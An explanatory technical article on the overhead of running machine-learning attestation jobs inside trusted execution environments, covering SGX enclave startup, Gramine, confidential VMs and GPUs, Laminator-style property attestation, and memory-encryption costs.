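# The cost of running machine learning inside trusted execution environments: startup, computation and attestation to many verifiers

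## What is a trusted execution environment, and what can it prove?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose code and data the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or alter. The hardware can also sign a statement about the program running there, which a remote party can check. Computing inside TEEs is called confidential computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Common Terminology for Confidential Computing* (2022), an industry glossary, gives a TEE three attributes: data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity. A hospital that processes patient records on a rented machine cares mostly about data confidentiality. Data integrity and code integrity make it possible to prove something about a machine-learning model to a person who has never had access to it.

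A regulator, for example, may want to check whether a diagnostic model is as accurate as its owner reports, but the owner will not hand over the model. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this kind of problem and describes the drawbacks of existing solutions. The owner could send the model to a trusted certifier, such as the model-sharing company Hugging Face, but that still means handing it over. A zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without seeing the secrets behind it, keeps the model private but requires a lot of computation. In one scheme the paper cites, a single training pass over about 260,000 records took 72 seconds for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use. Secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute jointly on data that none of them reveals, requires the regulator to be online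 and a new training run for every verification.

In Laminator, a framework presented at the CODASPY security conference in 2025, the owner runs the accuracy test inside a TEE and gives the regulator the signed result. The owner is the prover, the party that runs the job, and the regulator is a verifier, a party that checks the result. Attestation means producing a signed statement that a remote party can check. It is called property attestation when the statement concerns a property of a model, a dataset or an output, such as a model's accuracy.

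### What the hardware isolates, and from whom

A program inside a TEE works on unencrypted data, so its overhead can be fairly low. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that the program computes in isolation from other code and that its data are encrypted again when they leave for main memory. Homomorphic encryption, by contrast, computes on data that stay encrypted throughout, which can take up to 10,000 times as much computation as working on unencrypted data, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025). ANSSI also notes that the first code loaded into a TEE is not confidential, because the processor needs it unencrypted to start. An owner who wants to keep a model secret therefore starts a small program that can be public, checks its attestation, and only then sends it the encrypted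 weights.

A cloud customer usually fears the cloud company, its staff or another tenant, but in property attestation the party with a motive to cheat is the prover, who controls the machine. Duddu and colleagues therefore treat everything on the prover's platform outside the TEE as hostile, including the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). The prover can swap the test file on disk, give the program a different model or replay an old result. The prover can also switch the machine off, which no TEE prevents, and the threat models generally exclude denial of service.

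Researchers differ on which attacks they consider. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) includes an adversary who can take snapshots of memory. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which extends Laminator's approach to large language models, excludes physical attacks, such as a device inserted on the memory bus, and side channels, which are leaks through such things as timing or memory-access patterns. Duddu and colleagues argue that a leak of the model or its data doesn't matter for their purpose, integrity, because a stolen weight does not change an accuracy figure. However, someone with a stolen attestation key could sign any figure, and attackers have found ways to extract such keys from Intel's hardware.

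### Enclaves, confidential VMs and confidential GPUs

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a single process, called an enclave. The enclave sits in the memory of an ordinary application and exchanges data with it through defined entry and exit points. Its code and data occupy a limited, reserved region of protected memory called the enclave page cache (EPC). The user has to trust very little beyond the processor and the code inside the enclave.

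Enclaves are awkward to program because ordinary software constantly relies on the operating system for files, memory and network connections, and here the operating system is assumed to be hostile. With Intel's original toolkit, developers had to divide their programs into secure and insecure parts by hand. A library OS, such as the open-source Gramine, removes most of this work. It is a thin layer inside the enclave that intercepts the program's requests, handles some itself and passes the rest out under protection. Unmodified Python programs can then run in an enclave. The developer supplies a manifest, a file that sets the enclave's size and lists the files the program may open. Gramine checks "trusted" files against a stored hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) and lets the program open "allowed" files without a check. However, Chrapek and colleagues found that a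 system call Gramine does not fully implement can slow a complex workload considerably.

A confidential VM protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP work this way, and existing software runs on them without adaptation. But the user has to trust the entire guest operating system and its services, and also has to encrypt the disk, which Gramine does automatically for enclaves. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious exposure. Many companies manage their cloud software with Kubernetes, and a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential VM with full privileges. Memory encryption doesn't protect against this, because the administrator is working inside the VM. The paper's remedy is to release keys only to an application that has itself passed attestation,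 and to disable memory dumps in the guest system. A dishonest prover could use the same kind of access to interfere with an accuracy test after the machine has started, so a verifier needs to know that the approved system image prevents such access.

A confidential GPU extends the protected area to the accelerator, where most large models run. It depends on a confidential VM on the CPU. The GPU starts in a protected mode, attests its own firmware and configuration, and exchanges encrypted data with the VM through a bounce buffer, a piece of shared memory that neither side needs to trust. The user must trust the GPU maker as well as the CPU maker. Chrapek and colleagues note that NVIDIA's H100 does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory or the NVLink connections between GPUs, while the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)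 still named the lack of support for several GPUs at once as the central limitation for checking frontier training runs. Blackwell does support several GPUs in one machine. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models across eight B200 GPUs in one confidential machine. They did not measure connections between machines, which a run on thousands of GPUs needs.

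### From measurement to quote

Attestation relies on a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of code, data or a model that others can compare with a known value. When an SGX enclave starts, the processor hashes its initial memory into a value called MRENCLAVE. With Gramine, this value also covers the manifest and, through it, every trusted file, so changing one line of a Python script changes the measurement. Similarly, the hardware measures the system image of a confidential VM.

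A measurement taken at startup cannot include results that the program computes later, so the hardware adds a short field that the program fills with data it chooses. The measurement, this data and a signature that anyone can trace to the hardware maker together form a quote. According to Gramine's *Attestation and Secret Provisioning*, a program gets a quote by writing its data to one special file and reading the quote from another. Because the field is short, programs usually put a hash of the result there and send the full result alongside the quote. To check the quote, the verifier also needs certificates, revocation lists and reference values, which engineers call collateral.

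Laminator has four kinds of enclave. A dataset enclave reports how an attribute is distributed in the training data, such as the ratio of women to men. A training enclave trains a model and attests which data and settings produced it. An inference enclave attests which model and input produced each answer. A metric enclave, the kind needed for the regulator's question, measures accuracy, fairness and robustness.

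The prover starts this enclave, and Gramine loads Python, the machine-learning library PyTorch and a short script, the "measurer". The script opens the model and the test set. Laminator replaces Python's normal file-opening function with one that reads each file into memory and hashes it in the same pass; otherwise the prover could let the enclave hash one file and then substitute another before the test. Next comes the test itself. For a model M and a test set D of N examples, each an input x with its correct label y, the script computes

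accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1[M(x) = y],

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then writes a small text record that binds together the hash of the model, the hash of the test set and the accuracy, puts a hash of this record into the data field and requests a quote. Record and quote go to the regulator. The weights stay where they are.

The regulator's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, hashes the record and compares the hash with the data field. It then looks up the enclave's measurement in a list of approved enclaves, which is hard-coded in the prototype. Each entry includes a template for the claims that enclave may issue, so an enclave approved for measuring accuracy cannot issue claims about the training data. Accuracy figures are sent as text because comparing floating-point numbers can cause rounding errors. Finally,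 the regulator compares the test set's hash with that of a dataset certified by a trusted body.

For language models, Chantasantitam and colleagues keep this structure and add evidence from the GPU and hashes of the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into units for the model. Their data field also carries a challenge from whoever requested the job, which gives assurance that the quote was made recently. Verifiers usually get this assurance, called freshness, by sending a random number. A quote needs to be recent if it supports a claim about the service a hospital is using this morning, but not if it reports the accuracy of a fixed model on a fixed test set, because that accuracy does not change.

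### What the signature establishes

A valid quote establishes that a program with a given measurement ran on genuine hardware and put a given hash into its data field. Any further conclusion needs more argument. If the prover writes a two-line program that prints "accuracy 99%" without opening any model, the hardware will sign that output too, but the quote will contain the two-line program's measurement, which won't be on the regulator's list of approved measurements. The check therefore depends heavily on that list, and somebody has to read the approved source code and confirm that it produces the approved measurement. Schnabl and colleagues propose to publish the system image and build scripts so that anyone can do this.

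Approved code can still be wrong, and Duddu and colleagues note that attestation guarantees which computation was done, not that it was correct. Their example is differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model reveals about any one person's record. A quote can confirm that a training run used a particular implementation of the method, but it would not reveal a bug in that implementation.

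Similarly, a quote can be valid even if the test set contains only a hundred easy examples, or if the owner secretly trained the model on it. Laminator therefore relies on a second root of trust besides the hardware maker. Outside certifiers vouch for datasets and for facts that no computation can establish, such as where data came from.

Schnabl and colleagues deal with the second of these tricks by keeping the test set secret from the model's owner, so the owner and the auditor now distrust each other. Their TEE first generates a pair of encryption keys and attests the public one. The owner uses that key to encrypt the weights, and the auditor uses it to encrypt the test code and data, so neither can read the other's material. The TEE runs the audit in a sandbox, which stops either party's code from interfering with the measurements, and publishes a single score bound to the hashes of the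 model, the audit code and the dataset. Both sides still have to trust the hardware maker, which in the prototype is Amazon's cloud division. They could repeat the audit on several makers' TEEs and let each reader choose which signature to believe, but every TEE would hold the secrets, so breaking any one of them would be enough to leak them.

A client also needs to know that the model answering its queries is the one that passed the test. Laminator chains attestations to prove this. If the quote for an answer contains the same model hash as the quote for accuracy, the client knows that the tested model gave that answer.

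### The parts of the bill

*Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, a poster by the Laminator group (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), divides such a job into four phases. Startup creates the Gramine enclave and launches Python. Data loading, which the poster calls pre-processing, reads the files, hashes them and prepares them for use. Computation is the training, inference or accuracy test itself, and attestation produces the quote. When the group attested the accuracy of a small image classifier on 10,000 test images, startup took 36.5 seconds, about nine tenths of the total. Data loading took 0.29 seconds, computation 3.49 seconds and attestation less than 6 milliseconds.

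Startup is a cost per TEE instance, while computation and attestation recur with every request. For n requests to one instance, the total time is

T(n) = S + n(c + a),

where S is the startup cost, c the computation for one request and a the attestation of its result. The sum c + a is the marginal cost. Data loading can fall on either side. A model that stays in memory between requests belongs to S, and a new test set for each request belongs to c. With loading counted in c, the poster's figures give 40.3 seconds for the first accuracy attestation and 3.8 more for a second in the same enclave.

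The formula assumes that requests run one after another, take equally long and never force a restart. It leaves out the verifiers' own work, which happens on their machines. The term *a* doesn't have to include a hardware quote every time, because a program can create a session signing key inside the TEE, have the hardware attest that key once, and then sign results in software.

### Overhead compared with what?

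Compute overhead is the extra running time of a job inside a TEE relative to the same job outside it. Many published overheads measure something else, and most leave out startup time, S. Duddu and colleagues report an overhead of at most 0.35% for accuracy attestation with Laminator, but their baseline is a job already running inside the enclave. The figure therefore covers only hashing and attestation, and excludes startup and any slowdown SGX imposes on the computation. That comparison suits a company that already uses TEEs and wants to know how much overhead proofs would add, but not one deciding whether to start using TEEs. The group's poster mentions a baseline outside the enclave but gives no timings for it.

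Overhead can also be measured against an ordinary virtual machine. When Chrapek and colleagues ran the language model Llama 2 on one processor, TDX had an overhead of 5.51 to 10.68% relative to the bare machine and 3.02 to 7.01% relative to an ordinary virtual machine. The difference comes from virtualisation, which most cloud customers use anyway.

With GPUs, the choice of baseline can decide the conclusion. Schambach and colleagues measured no overhead for their system, which adds protection for individual applications inside a confidential VM, compared with a plain confidential VM. In the same experiments, the plain confidential VM with its H200 GPU had 35 to 63% lower throughput than an ordinary VM with the GPU's protected mode off. Both results are sound, but a buyer who read only the first would badly underestimate the slowdown from an ordinary VM. Asad and Grunseid made the cleaner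 comparison by switching confidential mode on and off on a single host, though they did not measure startup or attestation.

Overhead percentages can also differ in which running time they divide by. Chantasantitam and colleagues attested a single answer from the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, using a baseline that already ran inside TDX. The job took 14.5 seconds without their measurements and 43.3 seconds with them. They report an overhead of 66%, which is the extra time divided by the longer running time. The overhead is 198% when divided by the baseline time instead.

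## How long does startup take, and why?

When Laminator attested the accuracy of a small image classifier, startup took about ten times as long as the accuracy test. SGX enclaves start slowly mainly because the processor builds them from small pages, one at a time, and hashes every page included in the measurement. The library OS then has to start Python and load the machine-learning libraries, which is also slower inside an enclave than outside. A confidential VM avoids much of this work, but one with a GPU must copy the model's weights over an encrypted link before it can answer a request.

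### Building an enclave page by page

The operating system builds an enclave with four processor instructions. ECREATE reserves a range of addresses. EADD copies one 4 KiB page into protected memory and records where the page belongs and whether the program may write to it or execute it. EEXTEND hashes 256 bytes of a page into the measurement, so a whole page needs 16 calls. EINIT then finalizes the measurement, and the enclave can run. It is safe to let a hostile operating system do this work, because if it altered a measured page or put it in the wrong place, the measurement would change and the verifier would reject the quote.

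A 4 GiB enclave has 2³² / 2¹² = 1,048,576 pages. Building it takes one EADD per page and, if the processor measures every page, 16 times as many EEXTEND calls, or 16,777,216. Li, Xia and Chen (2021), in *Confidential Serverless Made Efficient with Plug-In Enclaves*, timed both instructions on a small desktop computer with a 1.5 GHz Intel processor. The median was 13,000 cycles for EADD and 5,500 for EEXTEND. One page therefore costs

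13,000 + 16 × 5,500 = 101,000 cycles,

or 67 microseconds, and the whole enclave takes about 71 seconds. ECREATE and EINIT run once each and together add less than a tenth of a millisecond.

Servers are faster. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020), which describes a service that attests enclaves and gives them their keys, reports that a Xeon server added pages at 2,853 MB per second but measured them at 148 MB per second. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a software layer that reproduces SGX's instructions within a confidential VM, where adding a page took 1.0 microsecond without measurement and 25.3 microseconds with it. The table converts all three sets of figures to the same units.

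| Source | Adding a page | Adding and measuring a page | 4 GiB, nothing measured | 4 GiB, everything measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Xia and Chen, 1.5 GHz desktop | 8.7 µs | 67 µs | 9 s | 71 s |
| *Trust Management as a Service*, Xeon server | 1.4 µs | 29 µs | 1.5 s | 31 s |
| *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* | 1.0 µs | 25 µs | 1 s | 27 s |

The 4 GiB totals are extrapolations, but they seem about right. For a 1 GiB enclave on the desktop machine, the estimate from the cycle count is 17.7 seconds, and Li, Xia and Chen measured between 16.7 and 21.4 seconds, depending on how they built it. The totals leave out bookkeeping and the time spent moving pages out of protected memory when an enclave doesn't fit. Both older machines reserved only 128 MB for enclaves, so a large enclave overflowed while the operating system was still building it. On newer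 servers the enclave page cache can be as large as 64 GB, according to *SeSeMI* (2024), which describes a system for running models in enclaves on demand.

Hashing takes most of the startup time, and much of that time is avoidable. Li, Xia and Chen found that the OpenSSL library needed 9,000 cycles to hash a page, while the processor's instruction needed 88,000. They suspect that the processor runs extensive checks on every call, but Intel has not published the details. A small measured loader can therefore hash the remaining code in software and compare it with known values, which gives the same assurance in less time.

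The heap, which is empty working memory, doesn't need hashing if the program overwrites each page with zeros before using it, because this erases anything the operating system put there. The runtime in *Trust Management as a Service* does this, but Intel's toolkit hashed the initial heap when Li, Xia and Chen tested it. They put the saving from skipping the hash at 78,800 cycles per page. Since most of a 4 GiB machine-learning enclave is likely to be heap, this can cut the time a server takes to build it from half a minute to a few seconds.

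More processor cores don't make a single enclave start faster, because SGX can't add two pages to the same enclave at once. Starting several enclaves together adds a further delay, which matters to a prover who wants to test many models at once. In *Trust Management as a Service*, one server could start about 3,700 minimal programs per second without SGX but only about 100 with it, and starting more in parallel hardly raised that number. The cause was a single lock in Intel's driver, which made the enclaves wait for one another whenever they requested memory. In tests of *SeSeMI* on newer hardware, 16 enclaves of 256 MB launched together took an average of 4.06 seconds each to start.

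### Starting Python and PyTorch

Once the enclave is running, the library OS sets up its own memory and starts the program that the manifest names. Gramine's *Manifest syntax* uses the Python interpreter as its example. Python then opens its standard library, and the measurer script imports PyTorch, which loads many more files. Gramine has to hash each trusted file as it reads it. For each read, the enclave also has to exit to the operating system and return, which takes thousands of cycles.

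Li, Xia and Chen measured the combined effect with five small applications, including face recognition, text analysis and a chatbot. They used Graphene-SGX, since renamed Gramine, on the 1.5 GHz desktop. The applications took 0.03 to 3.5 seconds to start in an ordinary container and 17.8 to 36.7 seconds in an enclave. Loading libraries was 5 to 13 times slower in the enclave. The text analysis program, which uses 152 libraries, spent 13.5 seconds loading them, more than half of its startup time.

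That share is hard to reconcile with another figure in the same paper, which attributes 92.3 to 99.6% of startup to creating and measuring the enclave. Perhaps the higher figure counts library loading as part of creation. Either way, the detailed breakdown is more useful because it shows that building the enclave faster removes only part of the wait for a Python program with many dependencies.

### Adding memory while the enclave runs

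SGX2, the second version of Intel's enclave instructions, lets an enclave start small and grow later. According to Gramine's glossary, SGX2 allows memory and threads to be added and removed at run time and page permissions to be changed. When the program needs more memory, the operating system adds an empty page with the EAUG instruction, and the enclave confirms it with EACCEPT. Without this confirmation, a hostile operating system could add pages that the program had not requested. The processor fills each new page with zeros and does not add it to the measurement.

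On the desktop machine the two instructions took 12,000 and 5,500 cycles, together about a sixth of the time needed to add and measure a page at startup. However, this is slower than adding an unmeasured page at startup, which took 13,000 cycles. If the runtime already leaves the heap unmeasured, the advantage of SGX2 is that the program spends time adding only the pages it uses.

This work also moves from startup into the computation. A job that touches all 4 GiB would spend about 12 seconds on these two instructions at 1.5 GHz, spread over its first pass through memory. In the formula T(n) = S + n(c + a), this makes S smaller and the first request's c larger. Later requests avoid this delay if the program keeps the memory. A benchmark that reports only computation time can therefore make an SGX2 enclave look slower than an SGX1 enclave, even if the SGX2 enclave finishes the whole job sooner.

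SGX2 shortened startup by 31.9% for two of the five applications but lengthened it for the code-heavy ones. SGX2 adds each code page empty, and the enclave then has to copy the code in, hash it in software and have the page's permissions changed from writable to executable. The permission change takes 8,000 cycles and a second confirmation takes 5,500. Python with PyTorch uses a lot of both code and heap, so a sensible design would add the code before the enclave starts and the heap afterwards.

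### Laminator's startup times

Duddu and colleagues, the Laminator group, published two sets of startup times in 2024, one in a poster for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and the other in the first public version of the full paper. CIFAR is a benchmark of small colour photographs, and Census is a table of personal records from the 1994 US census.

| Job | Poster | First version of the paper |
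|---|---|---|
| 100 answers, CIFAR | 32.0 s | 32 s |
| Accuracy, CIFAR | 36.5 s | 36 s |
| Training, CIFAR | 36.5 s | 81 s |
| 100 answers, Census | not tested | 71 s |
| Accuracy, Census | not tested | 71 s |
| Training, Census | not tested | 71 s |
| Distribution of race or sex, Census | not tested | 75 to 93 s |

The Census jobs start more slowly than every CIFAR job except training, although the Census model is a small three-layer network and the CIFAR model is a larger image network. Startup for CIFAR training also more than doubled between the poster and the paper. Neither the poster nor the paper explains these differences. Reading the dataset can't be the reason, because it is counted separately as data loading. The paper's longer training run, 52 passes over the data instead of 10, can't explain the increase either, because training begins only after startup.

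The most likely cause of the variation is the enclave size set in the manifest, which the paper does not report. An enclave with twice as many pages takes about twice as long to build. Three Census jobs all took 71 seconds, so they probably shared a configuration. The Census scripts may also load extra libraries for handling tables. Some of the variation is noise. The job that averaged 93 seconds had a spread of 11 seconds, while most of the others varied by less than a second. Model size does not predict these startup times well.

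Startup almost certainly includes importing PyTorch, although the paper's definition doesn't mention it. The next phase, data loading, took only half a millisecond in the CIFAR inference job, which is too short to include the import. So some of the 32 to 93 seconds would be needed outside an enclave too. Nobody can calculate the enclave's share without startup times from outside SGX. Li, Xia and Chen's container times suggest that ordinary startup would account for a few seconds at most, though they used different programs and a slower machine.

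The missing comparison would be easy to make with Gramine's *PyTorch PPML Framework Tutorial*, which runs one image-classification script without Gramine, then in Gramine without SGX, and finally in an enclave. Timing all three would show how much of the startup time comes from Python, the library OS and the hardware protection. The version of the paper presented at CODASPY instead omits startup from its list of phases.

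### Confidential VMs and loading weights onto a GPU

A confidential VM starts by loading and measuring an initial system image, which is usually much smaller than the VM's memory. The remaining memory is not measured, and the guest operating system accepts it either during boot or when a program first uses it, much as an SGX2 enclave does with its heap. Once the guest has booted, Python reads its files through an ordinary operating system, without the enclave exits that slow library loading under Gramine.

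It is less clear how many seconds the protection adds to the boot, but a confidential GPU adds a step. According to Asad and Grunseid, the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after its own attestation and the VM's have passed. Startup on such a machine therefore includes at least one round of attestation before any customer asks for a quote.

For a large model, loading the weights is likely to take longer than that. The weights reach the GPU through the bounce buffer, and the processor has to encrypt them first. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, copies to the GPU ran at 3.5 GB per second with protection and at 51.6 GB per second without it. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has 140 GB of weights, so copying them would take

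140 / 3.5 = 40 seconds with protection, and 140 / 51.6 = 2.7 seconds without it.

The 40-second figure may be too high. In a separate test on a single GPU, large protected transfers reached about 10 GB per second, which would cut the time to 14 seconds. Transfer size and software settings probably affect the speed. Chunks of 64 MB moved at 9.6 GB per second but chunks of 256 KB at only 4.9 GB per second, because every transfer takes a fixed amount of time to set up. The rate was 10.2 GB per second with one or four processor threads but fell to 5.4 GB per second with sixteen. In the current software, one processor core does all the encryption for each GPU, and extra threads only compete for it.

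However, several GPUs can load weights in parallel because each has its own encrypted session. If eight GPUs each loaded an eighth of the weights at 10 GB per second, the copy would take less than two seconds. This best case assumes that the sessions don't slow one another down.

The comparison also assumes that the weights are already in the VM's memory. If they come from storage at 5 GB per second, reading them takes 28 seconds with or without protection. Software that reads and copies at the same time would then finish in about 28 seconds over a 10 GB per second link, and encryption would add almost nothing. At 3.5 GB per second, the link would still be the bottleneck. If the owner keeps the model secret, the weights arrive encrypted and the VM has to decrypt them first. Asad and Grunseid put the limit for one core at 13.9 GB per second, or about 10 seconds for 140 GB, but several cores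 can share the work here.

The weights then stay on the GPU, so this delay recurs only when the VM restarts or the operator changes the model. Forty seconds matters little for a service that answers questions with one model all day. But an auditor who tests twenty models of this size in turn would wait 40 seconds for each one, even if the VM never restarts.

### Ways to shorten startup

The simplest remedy is a warm pool, a stock of enclaves that the operator starts in advance. Li, Xia and Chen tested one with their five applications on a faster server. Even after software improvements, requests took 2.4 to 12.6 seconds when each needed a new enclave, compared with 15 to 900 milliseconds when they used one from the pool. The pool's 30 enclaves took up about 60 GB of memory, and a pool doesn't help with a burst of requests larger than the pool.

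Reusing an enclave for a second customer also creates a security risk. On platforms where customers supply their own code, a malicious customer could exploit a bug in the software that runs it, leave something behind in the enclave and attack the next customer (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2023, *Reusable Enclaves for Confidential Serverless Computing*). The enclave's measurement would still look correct because it covers only the initial state. Discarding the enclave after every job avoids this risk, but creating a new 170 MiB enclave took about 2.5 seconds in the paper's tests, and more than half of such jobs finish within one second.

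The danger is smaller when the code is fixed and only the data changes. *Secure MLaaS with Temper* (Li, Li and Gao, 2023) relies on this to share enclaves between users of a machine-learning service. In earlier designs, each user received a new enclave, which had to attest itself and load the model before it could answer. For ResNet152, a large image classifier, loading the model took longer than computing the answer. Temper loads the model once and keeps it loaded between users.

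It also prepares most of the attestation in advance. A "leader" enclave creates a key pair, puts the public key into an attestation report and checks the other enclaves that hold parts of the model. Each new user receives the same stored report. The user encrypts a random number with the public key, and the leader proves that it holds the matching private key by decrypting the number. This reduced the time needed to establish trust from 574 to 143 milliseconds. The server's part fell from 462 to 30 milliseconds, while the user's part stayed at about 110.

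Temper also returned answers 2.2 times as fast as the best earlier system, but that figure excludes attestation. Enclave reuse accounts for only part of the speedup, because Temper also splits large models across machines to avoid slow memory paging.

The argument for Temper's safety assumes that one user's data leaves nothing behind and doesn't affect another user's results, even when the enclave processes both users' data in one batch. It also assumes that the amount and timing of the data passed between enclaves don't depend on its content. Li, Li and Gao argue that ordinary neural networks meet these conditions, because inference only reads the weights and every layer has a fixed size. The program also overwrites its memory and registers with zeros after use. The argument fits the image classifiers they tested better than it fits a chatbot service that saves time by keeping parts of earlier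 conversations between requests. Such a service would need further separation between users.

Laminator's metric enclave is close to the favourable case. The measurer script is fixed and approved, and the prover is often the only user, so there is no second customer to protect. The verifier still benefits from a clean enclave, because a model file that exploited a bug in PyTorch could corrupt every later attestation from the same enclave, including those for other people's models.

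Restoring a snapshot is a compromise between reusing an enclave and creating a new one. Zhao and colleagues save a copy of the enclave's state just after launch and restore it when a job ends. The copy can be small because only the global variables need saving. The program's code never changes, and the heap and stack are still empty just after launch. The customer's program runs in the same enclave as the reset code and could attack it, so the compiler adds checks that keep the two apart. A second layer of attestation lets the next customer confirm that the reset took place. With this design, every job runs somewhat more slowly, and the customer has to trust the added checks as well as the hardware. *Cryonics* (Kim, You and colleagues, 2023) also uses snapshots to avoid the overhead of creating enclaves.

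A snapshot can also store libraries after they have loaded. Li, Xia and Chen call this a template and used it to cut the loading time for the 152 libraries from 13.5 seconds to 2 seconds. The processor still had to build the enclave, which took between 4.2 and 18.2 seconds across their applications. For a PyTorch enclave, a template would remove the repeated imports, but by itself it would do little to reduce the time spent adding and measuring pages.

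Sharing parts between enclaves would remove that delay too. The same paper proposes that an operator build and measure Python, TensorFlow and other public components once, as a "plug-in" enclave. Each new enclave would check the plug-in's measurement, which takes 0.8 milliseconds on the same machine, and then map the whole region in a single step. If an enclave wrote to a shared page, the processor would give it a private copy. No processor has the required instructions, so the tests emulated them by adding estimated delays to existing hardware. The projected reduction in startup time is 94.7 to 99.6%.

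Sharing also weakens isolation. Code in one enclave could use timing to infer which pages of a shared library another enclave had in memory. Today only the operating system can observe this, and the leak may matter for a private model. Shared components also have to stay at the same addresses for longer, which makes some attacks easier. One proposed mitigation is to move them after every 1,000 new enclaves.

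*Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* describes a software layer that runs inside a confidential VM and can clone a finished enclave. The clone shares the original's pages until one of them changes. Cloning took 93 microseconds per megabyte for enclaves of up to about 1 GB, roughly 20 times faster than creating them. At that rate a 1 GB enclave would be ready in about a tenth of a second, but its owner would have to trust the software layer as well as the processor.

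## Where does the overhead come from on a CPU?

Once a TEE has started, the processor computes almost as fast inside it as outside, because data in the processor's caches are unencrypted. Most of the overhead arises when the program goes beyond the processor core, for example to use main memory, the operating system or memory attached to another processor. As a result, a language model on one well-configured processor runs about 5 to 10% slower. On a server with two processors, the same kind of job can take more than three times as long if its data are placed in memory attached to the wrong processor.

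### Encrypting and checking memory

A processor fetches data from main memory in blocks of 64 bytes, called cache lines, and keeps recently used ones on the chip. Inside a TEE, it also decrypts each line when it arrives and encrypts it again when sending it back to memory. Intel measured the added delay at 11 nanoseconds per cache miss (a read of data that is not in the caches), as Lutsch, El-Hindi and colleagues (2024) report in *Benchmarking Analytical Query Processing in Intel SGXv2*. In tests for *TME-Box* (2024), which uses the same encryption hardware to separate parts of a program, encryption with an integrity check added at most 6.8 nanoseconds. An ordinary read from server memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, so encryption lengthens it by about a tenth.

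How much an enclave slows a program depends on the order in which the program reads memory. Lutsch and colleagues ran database operations inside and outside SGX enclaves on a Xeon server. Reading a long column from start to finish was only 3% slower inside, probably because the processor can predict such reads and fetch the data early. Random reads took about twice as long inside for a 256 MB array and nearly three times as long for an 8 GB one. Encryption alone can't explain the slowdown on random reads. SGX also adds checks whenever the processor looks up a page's location in memory, and random reads over a large area need such lookups constantly. A neural network mostly reads its weights in order, so its slowdown should be closer to that of the column scan.

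The same tests revealed a slowdown caused by a defence against Spectre version 4 rather than by encryption. Spectre version 4 is an attack that exploits the processor's guesses about whether a read depends on an earlier, unfinished write. Enclaves always run with the defence on, which makes each read wait until the processor knows where all earlier writes will go. Code that sorts values into bins and counts them took up to 225% longer. Switching the defence on outside the enclave slowed a related operation by the same amount, which confirmed the cause. Rewriting the counting loop to do several reads and then several writes cut the slowdown to less than 20%. The defence probably slows matrix multiplication little, because the positions it writes to are known in advance, but Laminator's dataset enclave does the kind of counting that the defence slows.

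Memory protection slowed programs much more in the first generation of SGX than in later ones. The processor kept a tree of counters and checksums in memory to detect altered or replayed data, and a single read could require several more to check the tree. On such a processor, sequential reads took up to 3 times as long and random reads up to 30 times as long once the data outgrew the cache, according to *HyperEnclave* (2022). Covering eight times as much memory would have added another level to the tree. Intel therefore dropped the tree from its server processors, according to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), an Intel paper first published in 2021.

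The speedup came partly from weaker memory protection. Server processors still block software attacks. They use a spare bit in error-correcting memory to mark each line that an enclave wrote, and they disable SGX if an enclave reads a line that something else has overwritten. But an attacker with a device on the memory bus can now alter or replay data, which matters most when the prover owns the machine. Gramine's *Introduction to SGX* describes Ice Lake servers as having no integrity protection against such an attacker, while the later Sapphire Rapids servers store a 28-bit check code for each line, which the attacker could still guess or replay.

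### Running out of protected memory

Early SGX processors reserved 128 MB for the enclave page cache (EPC), of which enclaves could use about 90 MB. When an enclave needed more, the processor encrypted a page, computed a check code for it and moved it to ordinary memory. When the enclave next accessed that page, the processor decrypted it, checked it and moved it back. *A Comprehensive Benchmark Suite for Intel SGX* (2022) reports that moving one page out takes 12,000 cycles on average. In the *HyperEnclave* tests, exceeding the EPC made sequential access 45 times slower and random access 1,000 times slower.

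Lutsch, Singh and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on neural networks in *Benchmarking the Second Generation of Intel SGX for Machine Learning Workloads*. A simplified AlexNet, an image classifier that needs 80 MB, just fitted into the old EPC and ran about 10% slower than outside the enclave. VGG19, a larger classifier that needs 1.4 GB, took 2.56 seconds per inference, nearly five times as long as it took outside. Moving pages takes long enough to explain most of this slowdown. VGG19 occupies about 340,000 pages, and moving them all out once takes about 4.1 billion cycles, or one second at 4 GHz. That is half of the extra time, before counting the time to bring pages back. On a newer server, AlexNet was 3% slower and VGG19 had negligible overhead.

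Server processors now support up to 512 GB of EPC per socket (the slot that holds one processor), but many support less. The server in the database tests had 64 GB per socket. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters has 14 GB of weights at two bytes each, which fits easily. The 70-billion-parameter version has 140 GB, which would fit in a 512 GB EPC but not a 64 GB one. An enclave larger than the EPC still runs, but it has to move pages in and out of the EPC, as early enclaves did.

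### Leaving the enclave

A program has to leave the enclave and re-enter it every time it makes a request to the operating system. According to Gramine's *Performance tuning and analysis*, each exit and each entry takes around 8,000 to 12,000 cycles, compared with about 100 for an ordinary system call. The exit also empties caches, so reads from memory are slow when the program resumes. The program must copy any data it receives into the enclave before using it, because otherwise the host could change the data after the program had checked it. Copying adds 15 to 50% overhead in programs that do a lot of input and output.

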